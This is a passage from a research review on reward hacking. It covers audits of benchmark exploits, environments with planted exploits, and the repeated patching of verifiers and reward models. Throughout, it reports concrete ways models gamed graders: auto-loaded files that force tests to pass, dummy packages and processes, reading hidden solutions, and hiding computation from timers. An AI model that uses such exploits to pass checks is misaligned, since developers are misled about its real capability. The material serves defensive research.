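The result also depends on what the auditor lets the attacker do. Rajan asked for wrong patches that pass the tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that also looks for flaws in the grading software. A coding agent reads the benchmark's code, checks it against eight classes of known flaw, and builds an exploit that works through the benchmark's normal procedure. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and earned nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task.

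SWE-bench Verified was one of the nine. A wrong patch usually works on only one task, but a nine-line file that the test software loads automatically can change every test result to a pass. That method works on nearly all the tasks, so Rajan's 22.4% and 57.8% count only the tasks with weak tests. Fixing the grading software can close a shared hole on hundreds of tasks, but weak tests need a separate repair for each task. After one round of repairs, BenchJack's original exploits mostly stopped working. When Wang and colleagues ran the tool again, however, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Benchmarks that ran the agent and the grader in the same process remained easy to attack.

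In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich and colleagues looked for exploits specific to each task. They ran more than 40,000 attacks on 1,860 command-line tasks and confirmed exploits in 331. Of the 3,632 hacks, 2,243 passed without implementing any real logic. Many tasks had several independent weaknesses. One task required setting up a virtual display that supported three screen sizes. Attackers passed by installing empty packages under the right names, by starting a dummy process with the expected name, or by replacing the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the expected answer.

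This audit's count of hackable tasks is uncertain. Two later papers by overlapping teams report the same 3,632 hacks, but Zhong and colleagues count 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968, while Zeng and colleagues count 409 out of 1,860. For Terminal Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks included, the figure rises from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. Both papers used the same attackers, so the difference comes from how the teams counted. The individual hacks are better established, because the teams manually checked the first 49 environments in which the judge had found a hack and found no false positives.

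### Planting exploits on purpose

When an audit finds no exploits, the auditor cannot tell whether the task has none or the attacker was too weak to find them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this uncertainty in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the exploits themselves. The designer specifies a set of hacks and wraps an existing environment in software that handles each of the model's actions. For each hack, a function returns 1 if an action triggers it and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the model used it.

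The team built such environments from 21 text games and gave the model access to a simulated file system. In Wordle, for example, one hidden file contains the answer, and a bug in the source code makes the game accept words that are too short. Across twelve models, an average of 17.2% of runs used a planted exploit. Models hacked more often as the games got harder, and a model that had hacked one game almost always hacked again later in the same run.

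In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. They put each task's reference solution and hidden tests in a folder named "admin", with a note explaining what the files were for, and software recorded any access to them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs without a warning, 15.9% when given a general instruction to avoid unintended solutions, and none when told not to access solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of runs without a warning, 59.8% with the general instruction, and 16.3% when told not to read the folder.

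These rates measure how often a model takes a particular shortcut when it finds one, but they are much less informative about shortcuts the designer did not plant. A model that cheats in some other way counts as honest, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. A model's results on one kind of exploit also poorly predict its results on others. Of four models they ran on several tests of reward hacking, GLM-5.2 opened planted files most often but was the least likely to write special cases for tests that contradicted the task. In the games, GPT-5.4-mini never read a hidden solution, yet it used the planted bugs in 40% of runs.

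Detecting an action with certainty also doesn't establish the motive. A model may open a file out of curiosity. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the planted solution, told the user, and offered to redo the task without it.

Developers could watch for exploitation during training by regularly testing saved versions of the policy on planted exploits. Putting the exploits in the training tasks is riskier. If they earn reward, the algorithm reinforces their use, and if the developer cancels that reward, the policy may learn to avoid only the planted files. Roth and colleagues leave the use of environments with planted exploits in training to future work.

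### What training experiments have tested

None of these audits tested whether repairing environments before training reduces hacking during it. Zeng and colleagues name this as future work, and Rajan makes no claim about training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that stricter access rules and better-protected grading cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing task success, but it evaluated models that were no longer training and so could not adapt to the new protections.

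*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports the closest training experiment, with hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. Zhang trained small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short programming tasks. One group earned reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about a hundred generated tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and flagged those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This audit predicted which tasks would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

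After 400 steps, the main model trained on the stronger tests solved only 0.2 percentage points more of the new tasks than the one trained on the original tests. The weaker original tests had inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the rate at which they rewarded wrong programs did not grow during training. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so the policy had apparently not learned to exploit the tests. Hacking did become widespread in the unprotected run by Lu and colleagues, which trained a larger model on tasks with deliberate loopholes.

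*Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that, on larger coding tasks, strengthening the tests improved the model's performance on new tasks, even though its scores on the training tasks fell. This doesn't show that the policy hacked less. To test that, an experimenter would have to train the same policy on audited and unaudited versions of the same tasks, long enough for hacking to emerge in the unaudited version. They would then have to look for exploits that the audit's attacker missed, since a stronger policy would find those.

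## Does repeated patching end the exploits or move them?

After a developer closes an exploit, the policy may find another as training continues. If a task has a limited number of exploits, enough repairs will eventually remove them all. But each repair could instead push the policy towards a different exploit, which is called displacement, and the hacking would never stop.

The greatest-common-divisor task shows how a patch could move an exploit instead of ending it. Suppose the developer adds the test at *a* = 15, where the right answer is 5. A policy could pass with a line that returns 5 at 15 and 1 for every other number that is one less than a power of two. That line is wrong at 63, where the right answer is 21. The developer could then add a test at 63, and the policy could add another special case. A test on a hundred random numbers would be much harder to get around, so the kind of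 repair matters as well as the number.

### What the theory rules out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of a reward that nobody can hack. They compare the true reward with a proxy, the reward that training uses. J(π) stands for the average total reward that a policy π earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

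J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the measured reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the measured reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

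The robot chooses whether to clean each of three rooms, so it has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers all policies, including those that choose actions at random. For this larger set, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value, which makes it useless for training, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The simplest version of the proof uses policies that toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one. Suppose some policy π has the same true value as the mixture that picks the best policy 60% of the time, and the same proxy value as the 80% mixture. The 70% mixture then scores higher than π on the true reward but lower on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies identically.

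Training gradually shifts the probabilities a language model assigns to its outputs, so the larger set of policies is the relevant one. Adding a few tests rarely makes a test suite rank every possible patch correctly, so in theory almost every repaired verifier remains hackable.

However, Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, so the policy may never find the remaining exploits. Their definition counts every disagreement, however small or hard to reach, including harmless ones where excellent behaviour earns a low score and training is unlikely to discover that behaviour. The theorem also doesn't rule out a perfect verifier for a narrow task, such as a calculation in which only the final number matters.

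They also prove that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a copy of the true ranking. A training run passes through a finite number of policies, one per step, so an imperfect verifier could be safe for all of them. But the developer can't list those policies in advance, because they depend on which verifier is used in training.

The result is more hopeful under the looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), where a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that reward functions repaired by its method are not hackable in this sense. Training on the repaired reward is therefore guaranteed to end no worse than the base policy, but some exploits may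 remain.

### Counting repairs

A simple model shows how much depends on what each repair leaves behind. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a policy can find 10 exploits in a task. Each repair closes one and opens *r* new ones on average, perhaps because the new check has a flaw of its own. After *k* repairs, the average number of open exploits is

10 − *k*(1 − *r*)

which reaches zero after 10 / (1 − *r*) repairs. That is 10 repairs if *r* = 0, about 14 if *r* = 0.3, and 100 if *r* = 0.9. At *r* = 1, each repair replaces one exploit with another and the work never ends. If each repair takes two days and the developer makes them one after another, 14 repairs take four weeks, as long as Beam's entire reinforcement learning run.

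The model assumes that every repair works. If only seven in ten do, and every repair, successful or not, still opens 0.3 new exploits on average, removing the 10 exploits takes 10 / (0.7 − 0.3) = 25 repairs. Failed repairs can be much more common than that, since Rajan confirmed only one of seven repairs that a judge had approved. The model also leaves out repairs to shared grading software, which fix many tasks at once, and assumes that the policy's skill stays the same.

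### Alternating attack and repair

Zeng and colleagues tested repeated patching in October 2026. Some of the 409 hackable tasks in their audit of 1,860 had verifiers that checked very little. In one task, the model had to repair a script that copies a disk image. The attacker's script gave the original file a second name instead of copying it, and passed because the verifier checked only that a file with the right contents existed. Another attacker wrote a disk-monitoring program that ignored the diagnostic data and guessed each disk's health from names such as "failing_hdd".

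Their system first isolates the verifier. It runs the reference solution in a disposable workspace, records which files change, and uses that record to list the outputs the verifier needs. The verifier runs in a separate sandbox that receives only the listed files. The list is broad at first and usually includes the whole working directory, so a forged file can still get through.

The system then alternates between attack and repair for up to 15 rounds. For most tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna did both. It is weaker than the models that Zeng and colleagues used for the final tests, so they let it read the verifier's code while attacking. In each round it gets three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task, and a judge discards any legitimate solutions. If an attack succeeds, the model proposes a repair to the workspace, the verifier or the list of files.

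A repair must pass three checks before the system accepts it. A reviewing model looks for changes that weaken the tests or alter the task. The system reruns known honest solutions, all of which must still pass. Finally, a fresh copy of the solving model attempts the task from the original instructions alone. If a repair fails, the system returns the reasons to the repairing model, which tries again. Once a repair passes, the next attack targets the repaired version.

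On an image-classification task, the repaired verifier accepted all 11 known solutions, but the final check showed that a new honest solution needed a file that the repair no longer sent to the verifier. The repairing model restored the file and kept its new tests.

### What fifteen rounds achieved

Zeng and colleagues evaluated the repairs on the 102 command-line tasks they used to compare attackers. The tasks come from the benchmark Terminal Bench, and Luna could both solve and hack all of them. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, succeeded in three attempts per task.

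| Stage | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without the verifier's code | Attacks that succeed with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| After isolation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Round 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Round 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| Round 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| Round 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Isolation accounts for most of the improvement against attackers who can't read the verifier's code. It does little against those who can, because they find weaknesses in the checks themselves.

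The gains from patching shrink as the rounds continue. Against an attacker who has the code, the success rate fell by almost 10 percentage points per round over the first two rounds, but by only 0.8 over the last five. At that pace, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds. Repeated retraining of reward models also tends to plateau.

The system stops working on a task when Luna's attacks fail, so this plateau doesn't mean that the exploits were running out. Opus 5 could still hack 71.6% of the tasks at that point at least once in three attempts when it could read the verifier's code, and 17.6% when it couldn't. A policy in training usually can't read the verifier, so the second figure is closer to its situation. But a policy gets far more than three attempts at a task, and its rewards gradually teach it what the verifier accepts.

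The effect of repairs varied with the kind of task. On 155 automatically generated command-line tasks, repairs cut Opus 5's success rate when it could not read the code from 90.1% to 35.1%. On 53 tasks from KernelBench, which rewards fast programs for graphics chips, the rate fell from 93.1% to zero, but Opus 5 still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read the code.

### One repair or many

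To test whether repeated rounds were necessary, Zeng and colleagues also tried a single repair. After isolating the verifier, the system collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then repaired everything at once. The table compares this with the repeated repairs, with and without the validation checks.

| Method, after isolation | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without the code | Attacks that succeed with the code |
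|---|---|---|---|
| One repair, validated | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, unvalidated | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Up to 15 rounds, validated | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Up to 15 rounds, unvalidated | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

In their text, Zeng and colleagues compare the 63.1% from repeated repair with the 72.5% from the unvalidated single repair, a 9-point advantage. The validated single repair is the fairer comparison, and it puts the advantage at 20 points. They acknowledge that some of the advantage may come from extra computing. The repeated repairs cost about $153 in model fees, six times as much as the single repair.

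When repairs aren't validated, attacks succeed less often, but the verifier also rejects far more honest work. The pass rate for honest attempts fell to 74.8% after two rounds. In the repair-count model, an unvalidated repair may close an exploit and open none, but still make the task worse for training.

An earlier version of the system, which Zhong and colleagues published in June 2026, also rejected some honest solutions on Terminal Bench. It checked each repair there with one fresh attempt at the task, and the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. On a task about debugging a statistical model, a new test compared the submission's calculations with the reference solution's. The test blocked fake results but also rejected solutions that had reasonably changed the formula. The October version added reruns of known solutions and a review of each patch, which probably explain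 much of the improvement.

### Following one task through its repairs

One of the 102 tasks is to fix a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The bug affects how the library works out which parts of a combined mathematical model are independent of each other. Each successful attack led to a repair, and the next attack got around it:

1. The isolated verifier still received the whole working directory, so the attacker's own tests could replace the real ones. The repair accepted only the file that contained the fix and added tests that the attacker couldn't edit.
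2. The attacker replaced a comparison function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, with one that did nothing. The repair gave the verifier its own comparison function.
3. The attacker's code inspected the program that was calling it and overwrote the new function. The repair moved the comparisons directly into the tests.
4. Later attacks invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests, or ended the program early. The repairs calculated the correct answers independently and required every test to finish.

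Patching clearly moved these attacks elsewhere, but they eventually stopped. In the final test, Opus 5 read the repaired verifier and failed to exploit it in all three attempts. It succeeded in all three against the single large repair, which still relied on NumPy's comparison function. Three attempts is a small sample, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three with probability one in eight.

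On one KernelBench task, an exploit remained after repeated patching. The policy had to write a faster program for averaging numbers. GPT-5.6 Terra, which did both the attacking and the repairing on this benchmark, first tampered with the reference answers, then, while being timed, returned wrong answers that were quick to compute, and then stored a correct answer for reuse. After five repairs, it found no more exploits, and the system declared the task robust. Opus 5 then moved the calculation to the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't measure it.

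Testing a repaired verifier with a fixed set of attacks can show that old exploits are closed, but it can't detect whether new ones have replaced them. In the June study, Zhong and colleagues wrote their KernelBench test attacks once and ran them against every version of the verifier. None succeeded from round 8 on, but the attacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

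Some exploits can't be fixed by changing the verifier. One Terminal Bench task requires securely erasing a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the sandbox, an ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result, so no test can distinguish the two. The developer has to change the sandbox or drop the task.

### Patching while a policy trains

Zeng and colleagues used finished models, instructed to cheat, as attackers. A policy in training instead discovers exploits through reward and then uses them more often. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, training is harder to defend against because it moves the policy's outputs towards cases that the verifier gets wrong. A correction made once therefore stops working after the next round.

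The experiments by Lu and colleagues nevertheless give some evidence that patching can end exploits. Without repairs, 36.9% of attempts over the whole run were hacks, compared with 0.06% when the system repaired tasks during training. It needed only 11 original repairs, which it adapted and copied to similar tasks until all 256 were secure. The resulting policy also didn't hack new tasks with two kinds of loophole it had never seen, while the policy trained without repairs hacked them in 26% of its attempts.

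When the repair model worked on each task separately before training began, it fixed only 9 of the 256 tasks, and hacking was as common as with no repairs. When the system copied repairs between similar tasks, it fixed 192. The other 64 remained exploitable throughout training, yet only 0.05% of attempts were hacks. The policy could have shifted its hacking to those tasks, but it hardly did so in 160 steps. Lu and colleagues suggest that too few exploitable tasks remained for hacking to spread.

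Tasks with too few tests needed more work, and on 32 of them the system added tests 88 times, or nearly three times per task. In the repair-count model, this implies an *r* of about 0.64 if each task started with one exploit, but near zero if each started with three. The number of repairs alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a developer is removing old exploits or creating new ones. Counts of detected hacks can also mislead, because penalising visible signs of hacking can make the hacking harder to detect.

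In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found much more persistent displacement. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them modelled on real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed. A policy read the rules and wrote a plan, and another model simulated the outcome and scored it. After each round of training, the system added a written rule against every successful loophole to the policy's instructions. Plans that broke a rule earned no reward.

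Liu and colleagues ran five of these environments for 100 rounds, and the policy found new loopholes throughout. In the environments based on drug patents and credit cards, later plans followed the wording of the new rules but used the same underlying trick. Training helped the policy find loopholes. It found 61.3% of the historical loopholes, compared with 42.8% for an untrained copy of the model that saw a growing list of rules.

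The two studies' designs favour opposite results. Lu and colleagues built their loopholes into the tasks, so there were only a few kinds to find, and their repairs removed the access or the weak check that made an exploit work. In Liu and colleagues' study, the scoring stayed the same and the new rules mostly blocked particular wordings. In their environments with planted loopholes, the policy ran out of discoveries much sooner than in those based on real regulations. Real training environments contain accidental flaws, so the low hacking rates in Lu and colleagues' experiments may be hard to reproduce there.

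The later loopholes in the 100-round runs also tended to score lower than the best early ones. Displacement might therefore do less damage over time if honest work earns more than the exploits that remain. This doesn't apply to coding tasks with pass-or-fail tests, because even the last remaining exploit earns the same full reward as a correct solution.

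## How are reward models retrained on the policy's own outputs?

When a policy learns to exploit a mistake in a reward model, developers correct the mistake by training the reward model further on new labelled examples. They can't fix it by editing code, as they could with a verifier, because the mistake isn't stored in any single one of the model's millions or billions of parameters. The most useful examples usually come from the current policy, because the old data no longer covers its outputs.

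Verifiers have replaced reward models for much of mathematics and coding. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reward models are still valuable for work such as counselling and creative writing, where no program can check quality and no rubric lists everything that matters.

### The retraining cycle

Each round of retraining has four steps:

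1. The current policy writes at least two answers to each prompt.
2. Raters, or a model standing in for them, mark the better answer in each pair.
3. The developer fits the reward model to these comparisons.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model, and its outputs supply the next round of comparisons.

Most developers fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer:

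P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₂) − R(x, y₁)))

Here x is the prompt and R(x, y) is the score of answer y. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer would not change them.

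Training minimises the average of −log P over the labelled pairs, where P is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore have the most influence. If the model scores the greatest-common-divisor shortcut three points above a genuine repair, but a rater prefers the repair, that pair has a loss of 3.05, compared with 0.05 for a pair the model ranks correctly by the same margin.

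The policy then trains against the new reward model with the drift penalty described earlier. For a single answer, the penalised score is

R(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The fraction is the answer's probability under the current policy π divided by its probability under π₀, the policy at the start of the round. If training has made an answer 100 times more likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence of π from π₀.

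*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes the retraining cycle as a game between two players. One player fits the reward model to all the human labels collected so far. The other finds the policy that scores highest on that model, which exposes the error that a policy can gain the most by exploiting. Raters then compare that policy's outputs, and their comparisons are added to the data for the next round.

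In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human labels, partly because the reward models were poorly calibrated on high-scoring answers. The same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens without such updates. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters so they could track true quality throughout training. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score peaked and then fell, a sign of overoptimisation. The fall was less severe when the reward model used for training was larger or had more labelled data. The models in both studies are out of date, but later experiments still use the gold-model method.

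### What four rounds achieved

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeatedly retraining the reward model stops overoptimisation. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their main reward models had 70 million, and the gold model that supplied the preference labels had 7 billion. In each of the four rounds, they collected labels on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

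The drift penalty was very weak, with β at 0.0001. A policy could reach a KL divergence of 200 nats from its start and lose only 0.02 points, which left it plenty of freedom to exploit errors in the reward model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, a policy that restarted from its original version each round kept a positive gold score even at that distance.

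The retraining rounds helped most when each new reward model trained on all the preference data collected so far. Training only on the latest 1,000 pairs worked less well, as did training on a fixed-size sample from all the rounds. By the fourth round, the pooled data held four times as many comparisons as either alternative, so its advantage may come largely from its size. Training on a growing dataset takes more compute each time, but policy training usually takes much more than fitting the reward model.

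Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data. With the small reward models, averaging either their scores or their parameters did no better than using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked nearly as well by the fourth round as pooling the data. Both methods require running every past reward model on every output.

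The gains from retraining shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The reward model matched the gold model more closely on the outputs it was trained on, but the two still diverged as the policy drifted further.

Which policy each round started from mattered at least as much as the reward model. Restarting from the original policy every round was the most reliable. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Its outputs had lost much of their variety, which left the algorithm few alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the older and newer policies improved the average, but the runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

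This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding in coding, where correcting the tests did not remove a hacking behavior the policy had already learned. It also makes retraining compute-intensive. Four rounds took 24,000 steps of policy training, but the final policy benefited only from the last 6,000 and the improved reward model.

The gold model labels instantly, so the experiment can't show how long real labelling takes. Its labels are also always consistent, while people make mistakes that more of the same labels would reinforce. A policy of 410 million parameters probably finds fewer exploits than a modern one, which may make the plateau look gentler than it would in a large run.

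### Updating both models at every step

Wolf's experiment keeps the reward model fixed for thousands of steps at a time. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead updates its reward model at every step of policy training. The method, also called Cooper, applies to mathematics problems with a known answer. Its reward model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's attempt, and scores whether the attempt is correct.

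The labels come from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. When it accepts an attempt, it is right 96% of the time, but it accepts only 63% of correct attempts because many present the answer in an unexpected format. For each question, the policy writes 16 attempts, and Cooper picks one that Math-Verify accepts as the good example. Because a rejected attempt may still be correct, an assistant model creates the bad example by rewriting the good one to end in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the new answer fails. Cooper then trains the reward model to score the good example above the bad one, or skips the question if it has no valid pair.

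Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with training against a frozen copy of the same reward model. The frozen model began with 89.4% accuracy on a separate test. Around step 120, the average reward it gave jumped towards the maximum of 1.0, while the policy's accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems dropped from about 58% to below 52%. By the end of training, the policy's accuracy on school word problems had fallen to 30.8%, from 74.1% before training. With Cooper, average rewards stayed near 0.5, and the reward model's own test accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

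The same policy also avoided collapse when trained directly on Math-Verify. It averaged 57.5% across five tests, compared with 58.0% for Cooper and 54.9% before training. Training on the verifier alone therefore gives most of Cooper's advantage over the frozen reward model, and retraining the reward model adds about half a percentage point. Cooper also depends on a verifier that is almost always right when it accepts an answer, and no comparable verifier exists for counselling replies or short stories.

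The update never includes an actual exploit as a bad example. It may work because the rewritten solutions closely resemble the policy's current outputs, so the wrong answer is the main difference between them. To train the reward model on exploits directly, a developer has to find them first.

### Searching for bad answers that score well

One way to find them is to train a second policy to attack the reward model, as Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did with a method called Adv-RM. The attacker looks for answers that the target reward model R₁ scores highly and another reward model R₂ scores very low. For each prompt, it earns

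R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

T is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers. C is a constant that makes any answer scoring below T worth less than any answer scoring above it. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most from answers that the second model scores very low. With equal weights on the two models, the attack's success rate in a simulated test fell from 93% to 16%.

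The method treats disagreement between the models as a sign of poor quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary answers, which is practically none, and −0.70 on the attacker's answers. Disagreement is therefore much better for finding extreme failures than for grading ordinary answers.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three strong public reward models and found a different weakness in each. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter model rewarded answers without punctuation. Human annotators judged the attacker's answer worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. Language model judges agreed in 24% to 99% of cases, perhaps because the attacks fool some judges too.

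To repair a reward model, the developer pairs each attack with an ordinary answer that scored above average and labels the ordinary answer as better. No person reviews the pairs. Based on the human check, up to about a fifth of such labels could be wrong or meaningless for some reward models. The developer adds about 1,000 pairs to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch. Adding more pairs made the resulting policies worse, probably because the attacks are too similar to one another.

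After two rounds, the same attack method no longer succeeded. Compared with policies trained on an ordinary reward model, those trained on the repaired one kept improving for two to three times as many steps before overoptimisation set in, though in the simulated test their best quality was only slightly higher. The search misses any answer that both reward models wrongly score highly. Attacks on one model rarely worked on the others, so each new reward model needs its own search.

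Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, keep the reward model frozen while an attacker searches for exploits. They train a detector alongside the attacker to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity as it scores an answer. An attacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user), although it was not rewarded for this. Detectors trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. If this holds for larger models, a developer may not need labelled examples of every exploit.

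### Repairing the reward model and the policy together

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repairs both the reward model and the policy, for the special case of harmful content. An attacking model writes deceptive requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasion tactic, and it writes a harmful answer and a safe answer to each request. It more often uses combinations that have worked before.

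Each request tests both the policy and the reward model. The policy answers it, and a judge rates how harmful the answer is. The reward model scores a prepared harmful answer against a safe one. If only the reward model fails, the example goes into its training data. If only the policy fails, the request goes into the policy's training data. If both fail, nothing in the system would discourage the harmful answer, so the example goes into both sets.

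Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first, because the policy's new training depends on its scores. Their policy had 1.7 billion parameters and their reward model had 4 billion. The share of safe answers on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 75% to 95%. The targeted search used 4,000 examples, while training on 10,800 general safety comparisons instead raised the share to only 88%. The repaired policy refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 7%. Without extra examples of harmless requests that look suspicious, it refused 19%.

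When Liang and colleagues reran the attacker on the repaired system, its success rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The second test used the same attacking method, so a stronger attacker might still find more weaknesses, as Claude Opus 5 did on repaired verifiers. ARES also started from a finished model and covered only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how well joint repair would work on exploits that appear while a policy is training.

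### Making the reward model pessimistic

Searching for exploits is unnecessary if the reward model gives low scores to anything its data doesn't support. The drift penalty is a crude version of this idea, because it penalizes every unfamiliar answer, including good ones. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) build this caution into the reward model itself, without new labels.

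After ordinary training, they fine-tune the reward model to minimise

(average score of best-of-64 answers − average score of reference answers) + w · prediction loss

For each prompt, a base policy generates 64 answers, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The first part of the formula lowers that answer's score relative to an ordinary answer's. The second part, weighted by w = 10, penalises the reward model for scores that contradict the human comparisons, so an answer keeps a high score only if those comparisons support it.

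Xu and colleagues tested this on summarising posts, using 1-billion-parameter models. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the policy's summary to one written by a person.

| Reward model | Policy trained with drift penalty | Policy trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the drift penalty, the ordinary reward model performed very badly and the pessimistic one worked well. But the two models' best results were nearly the same, so a developer who already used a drift penalty would have gained little from the pessimistic model on this task. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic model scored 98.3%, against 91.8% for the ordinary model with a penalty.

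The pessimistic model let the policy drift about twelve times as far from its starting point without losing quality. This could matter in a long run, where a strong penalty would stop the policy from learning anything very new. However, Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee that compares the resulting policy only with policies whose outputs the preference data covers. A pessimistic reward model can avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, but it needs new labels to learn which of them are good.

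### When retraining fails

Baldo and colleagues report a case where retraining did not work. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy, the largest in any of these experiments, to reply to patients as a counsellor. The reward model was trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. The scores it gave rose throughout the 200 training steps, while the policy's results on an outside benchmark of mental health conversations improved and then worsened. By the end, about 60% of replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

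The team used the bad habits it had found to build about 15,000 new comparisons from outputs the policy produced in training. Each comparison ranked a reply with none of the habits above a reply with at least one. The team added these comparisons to the original data, trained a new reward model and restarted the policy's training. The policy's score on the outside benchmark rose and fell just as before, and its new exploits were mostly different from the old ones.

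The new labels may partly explain this. A language model judge decided which replies had a bad habit, and each preferred reply also had to score in the top quarter according to the old reward model. Any mistake missing from the list could therefore pass into the new data. No psychologist reviewed the new comparisons. The team also retrained only once, whereas Wolf and colleagues needed about three rounds to get most of the benefit. The result is still a warning against relying on held-out accuracy to check a retrained reward model. The old and new models had almost identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, 78.5% and 78.6%, so that test could not have predicted either failure.

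Baldo and colleagues propose an alternative, Dynalize, which keeps the reward model fixed and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and describes a habit that the reward model seems to score highly. A smaller judge then checks every new output for each listed habit, and each match lowers the output's reward by half a point. Dynalize removes penalties that no longer apply. Averaged over the last 50 steps, the policy scored 3.84 on the counselling benchmark, compared with 3.39 for training on the reward model alone. The language model that graded the benchmark had also written the penalties, which could have biased the scores towards Dynalize, but a second grader, Kimi K3, found a similar gap.

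Several habits, including the most common ones, persisted at low rates until the end, so Dynalize also limits exploits without quite eliminating them. Dynalize can't act on a habit until it has spread to several outputs.

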